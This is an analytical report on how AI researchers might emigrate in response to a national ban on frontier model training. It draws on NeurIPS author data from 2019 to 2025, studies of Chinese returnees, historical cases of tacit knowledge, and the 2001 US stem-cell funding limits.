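# International mobility of AI researchers in response to national research restrictions

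## What a national ban would restrict, and how talent could reach a rival

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached. Training one takes compute (specialised chips and the data centres that run them) and researchers who know how to use it. A national ban is a law in which one country, acting alone, forbids the training of frontier models on its territory or by its companies. Some plans for preventing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) begin with such a law. For example, a guest commentary at RUSI, a London defence think tank, urges Britain to prohibit that work "on British soil" before gathering a coalition of states.

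If one country forbids frontier training and others do not, the ban could cause talent export, in which people, work or knowledge move to a rival country and increase its research ability. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, warns that American firms could respond to a ban on new data centres by building them in the United Arab Emirates or China. It adds that staff of American laboratories already leave for foreign firms and take their expertise with them. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that clusters of innovation are hard to build and that a cluster crushed by regulation typically does not just move to another country. Neither text measures how many people would leave.

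### Five kinds of restriction

Different kinds of research restrictions leave scientists with very different choices, so evidence about one policy may not apply to another. The mildest restriction is to withhold public money. When the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, the research stayed legal, and scientists with private funding could continue at home. A territorial ban forbids the activity inside the country, whoever pays for it. Scientists who want to continue must go abroad, where the ban doesn't apply.

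Other rules decide who may enter a country or take part in a project. The United States has for years restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions in China's programme for merging civilian and military technology, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report. Such rules mainly divert people who would otherwise have come, but they can also unsettle those already in the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a survey in which 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

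A state can also stop its own people from leaving. InfoCom describes Chinese rules that let the authorities impose exit bans of months or years on citizens who breach export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a much lighter measure among its research questions, under which employees of a national project to build highly capable AI would have to report their international travel.

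Finally, a law can apply to people after they move abroad. American export law imposes duties on "US persons", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents, protected refugees and US companies wherever they are, so citizens who emigrate must still comply. Unlike an exit ban, a rule of this kind lets researchers leave but forbids them from doing the restricted work once they arrive.

A national ban, as defined above, combines a rule about territory with a rule about companies. The company rule would stop an American laboratory from training its next model in Abu Dhabi, but the ban would not stop the laboratory's engineers from resigning and joining a foreign firm. A government could close this gap with exit controls or with rules that apply to its citizens abroad, but it would then be restricting people as well as an activity.

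### Routes to a rival

Emigration is the most visible route. Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Employers can also offshore work, which economists define as moving it to another country, whether or not the staff go too. A national ban would stop domestic companies from doing this, but a foreign company with a laboratory in the banning country could move its frontier projects home and offer its best people a transfer.

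A researcher can write papers with colleagues abroad, share code or advise a foreign team without moving to another country. A ban on training models would leave most of this legal unless legislators restricted it separately.

Newcomers may also go elsewhere from the start, a change that a count of people leaving American laboratories would miss. A Carnegie China study, reported by InfoCom, sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 per cent were working there in the latest count, up from 57 per cent in 2022. According to the study, better opportunities at home and obstacles to entering the United States probably both contributed.

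Rival governments may spend more because they see an opening. Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, while the US government has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. But China has had trouble attracting foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A rival government might do better by recruiting its own nationals abroad or keeping students who have not yet left.

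### What a researcher carries, and what stays behind

A departing researcher is valuable to a rival largely because of know-how that is hard to write down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes the standard definitions by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in which explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and therefore stored and copied, whereas tacit knowledge has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into that form. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice or by working beside someone who has it.

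The best-documented cases come from nuclear history. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the case does not isolate the effect of missing know-how. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California comes closer to isolating that effect. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, notes that its designers had all the written knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying novel designs and materials, which made failure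 more likely.

Moving a skilled person often solved the problem. Early builders of cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, frequently could not get one to work from the published papers. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he hired a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it. But skilled people were not always enough. Britain's copy of the American bomb took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original and Britain had access to Fuchs in person. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

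Know-how also becomes less scarce over time. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy machines that do it. If AI training goes the same way, an engineer who leaves three years after a ban will be less useful to a rival than one who leaves in the first month.

The evidence on AI itself is thinner and comes mostly from staff moving between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop general methods and insights from spreading when researchers change jobs.

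A researcher also brings contacts. Colleagues abroad help researchers leave, and Dimke and Meyer-Olimpieva (2025) report in *Russian Scientists in the USA*, a project with 32 long interviews, that most of those who left Russia received invitations this way. After the move, the scientist draws attention to work done at home. Ganguli found that American citations to a scientist's Soviet-era papers rose once the author had moved to the United States, even though many of those papers had long been available there.

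A researcher who moves abroad leaves behind compute, colleagues and capital. The model weights, the trained numbers that make up the finished model, also stay behind unless the researcher steals them. Few destinations could replace all this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that only a few countries have the chips, energy and technical staff for frontier work, and *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

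China has less computing power than its supply of researchers would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data but measures electrical power instead, and arrives at about 11 per cent, probably because less efficient chips draw more power for the same work. Ownership figures leave out rented capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply of computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

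Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres overseas. If the Beijing developer Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). This is a company forecast relayed by an anonymous source, not an observed delay, but Moonshot expects its pace to halve even though it would keep its staff.

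How far could extra researchers make up for missing chips? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They write research effort *F* as a function of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and at 0 adding more of one is useless without adding more of the other. σ was estimated at 2.58 in the baseline model and at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a second model that assumes useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

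The value of σ matters a great deal for a rival that gains researchers but no chips. If compute and labour have equal weight and start in balance, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by about 47 per cent when σ is 2.58 and not at all when σ is zero. The data cannot settle which value is right, because the estimates rest on 27 yearly observations of companies and on the assumption that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

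### Counting departures

A simple model keeps the steps of the emigration route apart:

departures = N × w × o × a × f

*N* is the number of researchers whose work the ban forbids. Of these, a share *w* want to continue the banned work and would not switch to permitted research. A share *o* of that group get an offer abroad, the destination admits a share *a* of those with offers, and a share *f* of those admitted are free to go. The others may be held back by exit bans, by contracts and laws that would still bind them abroad, or by family ties.

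In an invented example, a ban affects 1,000 researchers, and half of them want to continue the restricted work. If 60 per cent of those 500 get offers, 80 per cent of those with offers gain admission and 75 per cent of those admitted are free to go, 180 leave. That is 18 per cent of the original group, even though the share at every step is moderately high. A share close to zero at any step would nearly end the flow.

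Each share must be a share of the people who passed the previous step. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 want to continue and 300 could get a foreign offer. Multiplying 30 per cent by 30 per cent gives 90 people. But if the offers go to the same 300 who want to continue, the right number is 300, and if they go only to people who would rather stay, it is zero. The interviews with Russian scientists give reason to expect some overlap, because people who want to leave write to their contacts and then receive invitations. A survey that asks all researchers whether they could find work abroad therefore cannot supply *o*.

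Researchers who leave a country may not go to its rival. After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would go to states such as Libya or North Korea. Carrigan writes that this exodus never happened, while many of the scientists emigrated to the West. A frontier researcher who moves from San Francisco to London counts as a departure but does not help China, so an estimate of how many researchers a rival would gain has to use that rival's offers and admissions.

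Headcount can also understate how much a few people matter. The United States had only about 50 fully experienced nuclear weapons designers at the height of the Cold War, by Dennis's account, and training one took roughly ten years. A small group of researchers also led early computer weather forecasting, and *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) attributes part of where the field developed to a few individuals' moves between Japan, the United States and Sweden. If know-how in frontier training is similarly concentrated, who the 180 are matters more than how many there are.

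### Moves that would have happened anyway

Researchers move between countries even when no ban exists. Leahy and Alfour cite Yann LeCun's departure from Meta to start a company in France and the return of several Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees to China, both of which happened while frontier training was lawful in the United States. Talent export includes only moves caused by the restriction, so an estimate must subtract those that would have happened anyway.

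Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without a ban. Economists estimate it using a control group, a similar group that the policy did not affect. If 5 per cent of frontier researchers left the country each year before a ban and 8 per cent afterwards, while the figure for comparable researchers not covered by the ban rose from 5 to 7 per cent, a two-point rise would probably have happened among frontier researchers anyway. The ban would then account for only the remaining point, or ten of the 80 annual departures among 1,000 frontier researchers.

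Ganguli applied this logic to papers by pairing Soviet articles by scientists who later moved to the United States with very similar articles by scientists who did not, and comparing American citations before and after the move. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) makes a similar comparison for chemists who fled Nazi Germany. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' research fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. A summary at the Cato Institute explains that this comparison was needed because American invention might have grown anyway in fields where Germans had been strong. The émigrés might also have chosen fields that were already growing in America, so Moser, Voena and Waldinger ran a further test based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and the increase remained.

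Borjas and Doran's *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* found little evidence that scientists already in the United States became more productive after the Soviet influx. This is compatible with the German finding, because the German émigrés raised invention by attracting new researchers to their fields, while Borjas and Doran studied scientists who were already there. Both groups of émigrés also moved to a country with ample money and equipment. Frontier researchers leaving the United States for China would face a shortage of compute, so the 31 per cent increase is a doubtful guide to what China would gain.

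A control group for measuring how an AI ban affects emigration would be hard to find. If robotics researchers in the same country were the control, a ban on frontier training might lead some of them to leave too, for fear that their field would be next. Their departures would raise the baseline departure rate, and the comparison would understate the ban's effect.

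## Where leading machine-learning researchers work and how often they move, 2019 to 2026

The longest data series on where researchers work while frontier training is legal comes from the author lists of NeurIPS. The Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, compiled it for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment, extended it to 2025 in September 2026.

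### Counting the authors of one conference

MacroPolo, the institute's research arm, which closed in 2025, described the procedure in *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Staff drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They recorded the countries of each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer or university. The 2019 sample contained 175 papers and 675 authors, and the 2022 sample contained 186 papers and 867 authors. Estimates about all authors at the conference have a margin of error of seven percentage points, and the margin is wider for smaller groups, such as foreign students who stay in the United States.

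MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for nationality, so it listed a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as coming from the United States. It counted graduate students in the country where they were studying. It counted a researcher at Tencent's American office as working in the United States, but also recorded the employer's home country.

A NeurIPS count would class Kaiming He as a researcher of Chinese origin working in the United States, with no sign that he moved in mid-career. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he co-wrote the paper that *Nature* ranks as the most cited of this century. He now has a permanent post at MIT and a second job at Google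 DeepMind. The count also identifies only some returnees, people who go back to their country of origin after study or work abroad. It records where researchers went to graduate school, which reveals those who took a higher degree abroad, but someone who went abroad only to work and then came home gets the same entry as a colleague who never left.

Company staff who do not publish are a larger gap in the data, because they include many of the people a national ban would affect. Researchers who move from universities to top technology firms publish less than those who stay, and a team that keeps its training methods secret may publish nothing about them. The few available figures on such teams differ from those for NeurIPS. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports, whereas about 35 per cent of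 NeurIPS authors in the United States took their first degree in China. On a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, the Chinese share was half. NeurIPS data can therefore show broad movements in the field, but they are a poor guide to the staff of any one frontier company.

### The counts for 2019 and 2022

In 2019, 59 per cent of the sampled authors worked in the United States, 11 per cent in China and 10 per cent in Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Chinese universities had educated 29 per cent of the authors, and American universities 20 per cent. But 56 per cent of the China-educated authors were studying or working in the United States, and only 37 per cent were in China. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* described the outflow as a brain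 drain.

By 2022 the American share had fallen 17 points to 42 per cent, and the Chinese share had risen 17 points to 28 per cent. Both changes are too large to be sampling error. The share of authors with a first degree from China had reached 47 per cent.

Researchers of other nationalities had also become less mobile, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). In 2019, 55 per cent of the researchers it tracked worked outside their country of origin, compared with 42 per cent in 2022. Nearly all Indian researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India. The pandemic, which closed borders for much of this period, may explain some of the decline. Because mobility fell among researchers from several countries, the decline is hard to attribute solely to American policy towards China.

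### The 2025 count

Ma and Yang kept MacroPolo's definitions but used AI tools to collect the biographies, which allowed a much larger sample. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The study covers the 10,280 authors whose undergraduate and graduate records could both be traced, according to *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. The sample is not random, and if authors in China have less biographical information on the public web than authors in America, the study understates China's share.

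China had overtaken the United States, with 4,174 of the sampled researchers working in China and 3,514 in the United States. Europe followed with 706, South Korea with 487, Britain with 312 and Singapore with 271. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares for both years, shown here beside MacroPolo's earlier figures.

| Conference and count | Authors | First degree from China | Working in China | Working in the US | China-educated authors working in China |
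|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 37% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% | – |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | about 3,150 | 46.3% | 27.1% | 46.4% | 56.6% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57.4% | 40.6% | 34.2% | 68.7% |

The two rows for 2022 differ. 세계일보 reports that Carnegie's baseline has 1,460 China-educated researchers, which implies about 3,150 authors in all, more than three times MacroPolo's sample. The two sets of shares still agree within MacroPolo's margin of error, so the difference hardly affects the trend.

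China's share rose by 13.5 points between Carnegie's two counts, and calculations from the table show two causes of about equal size. Chinese universities produced more of the authors, which would have added about six points even if the proportion of China-educated authors who work in China had stayed at 56.6 per cent. That proportion rose to 68.7 per cent, which added about seven more.

The share of authors working in the United States fell by 12 points. China-educated researchers working there account for only 2.5 of those points, having fallen from 14.7 to 12.2 per cent of all authors. Much of the rest reflects a fall in the share of authors with American first degrees, from 19.8 to 13.3 per cent.

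The number of leading researchers working in the United States may have risen even as their share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, fewer than half the 2025 total. If Carnegie's percentages hold for all authors, and if papers in 2022 had as many authors on average as those in MacroPolo's sample, the number of authors working in the United States rose from about 5,800 to about 8,800 between 2022 and 2025. Some of this increase reflects the conference accepting more papers and so including researchers further from the top of the field, but the data give no sign that the American research community shrank.

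Companies have fallen in the rankings of institutions based on NeurIPS data. In 2022 Google ranked first, and Microsoft and Meta were in the top ten. By 2025 Google had fallen to seventh, Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten, and Peking University and Tsinghua led the list. This could be because Chinese universities grew or because American companies published less of their work, in which case some of China's gain would come from a change in publishing habits. NeurIPS data cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

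The Economist separately counted more than 4,000 authors from the same conference. It found that 51 per cent had a first degree from China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, while the American share fell from 20 to 12 per cent, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese business report. Carnegie's figure for China is six points higher, probably because the samples differ. The Economist also projects that China could have twice as many AI researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend continues. This projection simply extends recent growth, much of which comes from young people. Digital Science, a data company, finds that 47 per cent of China's top AI researchers are still students, against 30 per cent in Western countries.

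### Foreign researchers in the United States

Of the 3,514 authors working in the United States in 2025, 2,300 (65 per cent) had earned their first degree in another country, slightly below the 69 per cent of 2019. The largest group, about 1,250 people or 36 per cent of the total, had earned theirs in China. That group's share had risen by four percentage points since 2022, even though a growing proportion of Chinese graduates stayed in China.

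These proportions matter for a ban because foreign researchers can return to their home countries. In the model of departures, the admitted share *a* is close to 1 for Chinese citizens who return to China. Researchers with American first degrees seldom move to China. The Carnegie Endowment reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, which implies only about 40 US-origin researchers in China in a sample of more than 10,000.

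Some reports misread this ratio as a measure of one year's moves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*, for example, describes one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. The ratio compares two groups of people who live abroad, regardless of when they arrived, and it leaves out Chinese returnees. Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States also reflects decades of migration, since it is the number of foreign-educated authors in the country minus the number of US-educated authors elsewhere.

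### Fewer arrivals or more departures

China's gain could come from researchers leaving the United States or from fewer going there. Carnegie's headline shares cannot separate these explanations because they are based only on first degree and place of work, so they count a researcher who returned to China the same way as one who never left. Tracking the same people over time shows who left the United States.

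MacroPolo's 2019 sample contained 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of them still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities and three in other countries. The six-year stay rate, or the share of foreign researchers still in a country after six years, was therefore 87 per cent. Historically, around 90 per cent of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate remained long term.

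Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. More than half of those at companies worked for the largest technology firms, such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 had founded start-ups. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities.

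These researchers had many reasons to leave during the six years. The US government delayed visa renewals and prosecuted Chinese scientists in cases that often collapsed, the pandemic interrupted travel, and frontier work became available in China. Even so, fewer than two in every hundred moved to China each year, on average. Because the group is small, its ten departures are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent over the period, but even at 18 per cent, more than four in five would not have moved to China.

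Another strength of the follow-up is that Sheehan and Zhuang accounted for every member of a group defined in 2019, so it covers the people who stayed as fully as those who left. But the group provides little evidence about researchers who arrived later, and recent graduates may leave more readily than people with permanent posts and families in America. Nearly half of those who stayed are professors, whose work a ban on frontier training might not affect.

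The Economist's count, as reported by VnEconomy, suggests that Chinese researchers who go abroad have become more likely to return. The share returning from abroad rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, while the share who stayed in China for further study and research rose from 30 to 68 per cent. If the return figures refer only to those who had left, about 38 per cent of the researchers were in China in 2019 (the 30 per cent who stayed plus 12 per cent of the other 70) and about 77 per cent in 2025.

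Nearly all of the increase comes from people who never left. Returnees made up about 8 per cent of the group in 2019 and about 9 per cent in 2025, because a larger share of those abroad returned but far fewer people were abroad. The calculation is rough, and its total for 2025 exceeds Carnegie's 69 per cent, perhaps because some researchers study in China and then emigrate.

The evidence in both sources therefore favours the explanation that fewer people go to the United States. Ma and Yang's data cannot show how much of this decline came from better jobs in China and how much from stricter American visa rules.

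Recent departures may not show up yet in Carnegie's data. *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, published by Báo Mới, points out that the data do not record when people moved, and Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, notes that most researchers now in America decided to go there years ago. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of the AI workforce by the European think tank Interface, offers a more current measure based on online job profiles. It reports that among workers in the United States who changed jobs, the share who took one abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025. The increase is notable, but it is measured only among people who changed jobs. If a fifth of the workforce did so in a year, 6 per cent of them would be 1.2 per cent of all workers. The figure covers moves to any country, and the study's workforce data exclude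 China's domestic labour force.

The 87 per cent who stayed could do frontier research in America throughout the six years. Sheehan and Zhuang count that opportunity among the reasons these researchers stayed, and a ban would remove it for anyone who trains the largest models. Their stay rate is a baseline for ordinary years, and departures after a ban could be higher. The effect on newcomers could be larger still, because a student choosing a graduate school has less to give up than a professor with a laboratory, and a count of departures would miss students who never came.

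### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

The Chinese frontier AI company DeepSeek publishes long author lists with its models, so outsiders can study its staff. In April 2025, the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, examined the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. The institution's 2026 update added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the total to 356 authors. More than half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the length of their stay did not meaningfully predict whether they returned.

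DeepSeek built models close to the frontier with a team in which most people had no foreign experience, so a country with a large supply of its own graduates can make progress without many returnees. The minority with foreign training may have contributed disproportionately.

The study of returns included only people who had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so its return rates do not describe Chinese researchers in America as a whole. Someone who earned a doctorate in California and then spent a career at Google would normally be excluded, which makes high return rates almost certain. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by selecting researchers by where they worked in 2019, before anyone knew who would leave.

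### Named returnees

Press coverage of returnees concentrates on well-known individuals. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, reported that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent. International Intrigue's *Is China winning the AI talent race?* describes two earlier cases. Song-Chun Zhu, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up university posts in China in 2020, and Guo-Jun Qi, who had worked at IBM and Microsoft, made a similar move in 2025. These cases show that some senior researchers return, but not how often, because nobody lists those who considered returning and stayed.

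A count of researchers returning to China can indicate a small or a large loss, depending on the size of the group they came from. For example, a recruiter might count thirty returnees from American AI laboratories and universities in one year. Carnegie's percentages, applied to all authors at NeurIPS 2025, imply about 3,100 China-educated authors in the United States. At the pace of the 2019 group, about 50 of them would move to China each year, so thirty would be fewer than expected. But if all thirty came from a group of 300 people who train frontier models, that group would have lost a tenth of its members.

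Uneven publicity also makes it harder to judge how often researchers move. International Intrigue notes that Chinese state media celebrate returnees, whereas a researcher who stays at the same American company for another year doesn't make the news. Some returns are also temporary. MIT Technology Review describes Chinese researchers who earn a doctorate in the United States, start their careers in China and later move back to the United States.

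Estimates by people in the field are not much more reliable. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back to China. That is close to The Economist's 28 per cent, but the student's acquaintances are mostly young and near choosing a first job.

Few researchers left the United States, but one who did founded a leading Chinese competitor. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to China, had led widely cited research during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which has raised more than a billion dollars and whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. He returned while frontier training was legal in the United States, so his move belongs to the baseline.

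## The 2001 US limits on stem-cell funding

The counts of machine-learning researchers come from years in which no government had forbidden their work. American research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) shows how scientists respond to a restriction. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research. Scientists were already warning of a brain drain, and researchers can now check that warning against data on job offers, changes of address and published papers.

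### What the policy allowed and forbade

Stem cells can divide repeatedly and produce specialised cells such as neurons or blood cells. Stem cells from an early embryo can turn into any cell type in the body, which made them promising for medicine. James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A laboratory can grow a cell line from one embryo. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying and that other laboratories can also use. Creating one normally destroys the embryo, which is the main reason the field is controversial.

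Every year since fiscal year 1996, Congress has attached a rider called the Dickey Amendment to the health department's budget, forbidding federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. A company, Geron, therefore paid for Thomson's breakthrough. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most basic biomedical research at American universities, announced that it would support studies of cell lines that others had derived with private money. The NIH planned to review the first applications on 25 April 2001 but cancelled the meeting days beforehand, while the new administration reconsidered the rules (Levine, 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*).

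Bush's policy allowed federal funding for research on cell lines that already existed when he announced it. It barred federal funding for deriving new lines and for studying lines derived later, even those derived with private money. It did not restrict private, state or local funding. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, point out that the policy also opened the first clear route to federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research, because the Clinton administration had invited applications but never made an award. Scientists saw the policy as a restriction because they had expected more.

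The limits still affected laboratory work. Bush said that more than sixty lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did. Scientists had derived all 21 on mouse cells, an outdated technique that made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A laboratory that studied newer lines with private money had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from its federal projects. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research, and Furman and colleagues think private funding was about the same.

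President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. The government may consider limits again, because the NIH announced in January 2026 that it would soon seek comment on ways to reduce or replace reliance on embryonic stem cells, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

The best-known departure, that of Roger Pedersen, came before the policy. Pedersen, a professor of reproductive genetics at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had derived two hESC lines there. Geron had once backed him, but he distrusted private involvement and wanted public funding. In April 2001, the same month the NIH cancelled its review, he had to suspend privately funded work on campus that aimed to derive more lines. According to Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes*,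 he also lost hope of American public money in April.

On 16 July he announced that he would move to Cambridge University in September, as Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that week. He told reporters that he wanted to do his hESC research "with public support" (also in the Los Angeles Times' *Uncertainty Is Thwarting Stem Cell Researchers*). Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, noted at the time that Bush was still considering what to do.

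Bush announced his policy three and a half weeks after Pedersen's departure was announced, so the policy cannot have caused the departure, although uncertainty about it probably did. Some later accounts, such as Research Money's *Cambridge Univ opens major stem cell research centre*, reverse the order and have him leaving after Bush's decision. The policy made Pedersen's two stem-cell lines eligible for federal money. Daily Bruin (2001) counted both among the sixty then thought to qualify, although Pedersen worried that the capped funding would be too small.

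If researchers start leaving while a legislature is still debating an AI ban, counting departures only from the day the law takes effect will understate the ban's effect, because the earlier departures will be included in the baseline. Writers made the opposite error with Pedersen when they attributed the move to a policy that came after it.

Britain did gain from the move. The Medical Research Council gave Pedersen £1 million to build a team, and he later became director of a new £16.5 million stem-cell centre in Cambridge. Hunter reported in *UK to open stem cell center* that Pedersen expected to attract leading American researchers. His group later derived a new type of stem cell from mouse embryos, according to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute.

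Pedersen's departure also helped raise money in the United States. *A refreshing change of climate* (Manier 2007) describes how it stirred fears of mass emigration, and Vaughan (2012) writes that it became part of the campaign for non-federal funding. That campaign led to Proposition 71, a November 2004 ballot measure in which Californians approved about $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Pedersen returned to California in 2012 for a sabbatical year at Stanford.

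*Pera Leaving Golden State for Down Under* (Jensen, 2011) reported that Martin Pera, a prominent stem-cell scientist, also left, moving to the University of Melbourne in 2011 despite having $7.4 million in California grants. Neither man's case shows how common such moves were.

### Job offers and plans to leave

In September and October 2005 Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, sent a survey to 1,033 stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and 365 gave usable answers. In January 2006 he sent a similar survey to 3,751 members of two societies for biochemists and physiologists. His control group was the 1,029 who gave usable answers and did not use stem cells.

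Levine published the results on job offers in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length. Stem-cell group leaders, who run their own laboratories, were 1.6 times as likely as those in the control group to have received a job offer in the previous twelve months. They were 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad and 7.5 times as likely to have had both foreign and domestic offers. Levine estimated that 12 per cent of stem-cell group leaders had both, which implies fewer than 2 per cent of the control group.

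These ratios are large, but the policy may explain only part of them. Levine surveyed scientists once, four years after Bush's speech, so he could not tell whether stem-cell researchers had received more offers even before it, since universities compete for people in a fashionable new field. His stem-cell group also included people who studied adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. About 27 per cent of the respondents neither used hESCs nor expected to. Scientists who were thinking of moving may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

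A job offer shows that an employer wants a scientist, and most reasons to decline one have little to do with the employer's interest. Levine's measure is close to *o* in the model of departures, the share with an offer abroad, but it covers all stem-cell scientists instead of only those who wanted to go. By definition, everyone in his 12 per cent also had an offer from another American employer, and could accept only one of the two.

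*The mobility of elite life scientists* (Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin, 2017) compares movers with stayers among 10,051 leading researchers. Productive scientists moved more often, but those who had recently won NIH funding were less likely to move. The quality of colleagues also affected whether scientists moved, and scientists, especially mothers, tended to stay while their children were adolescents. A new grant, a good department and a child's school are harder for a foreign recruiter to replace than a salary is to match.

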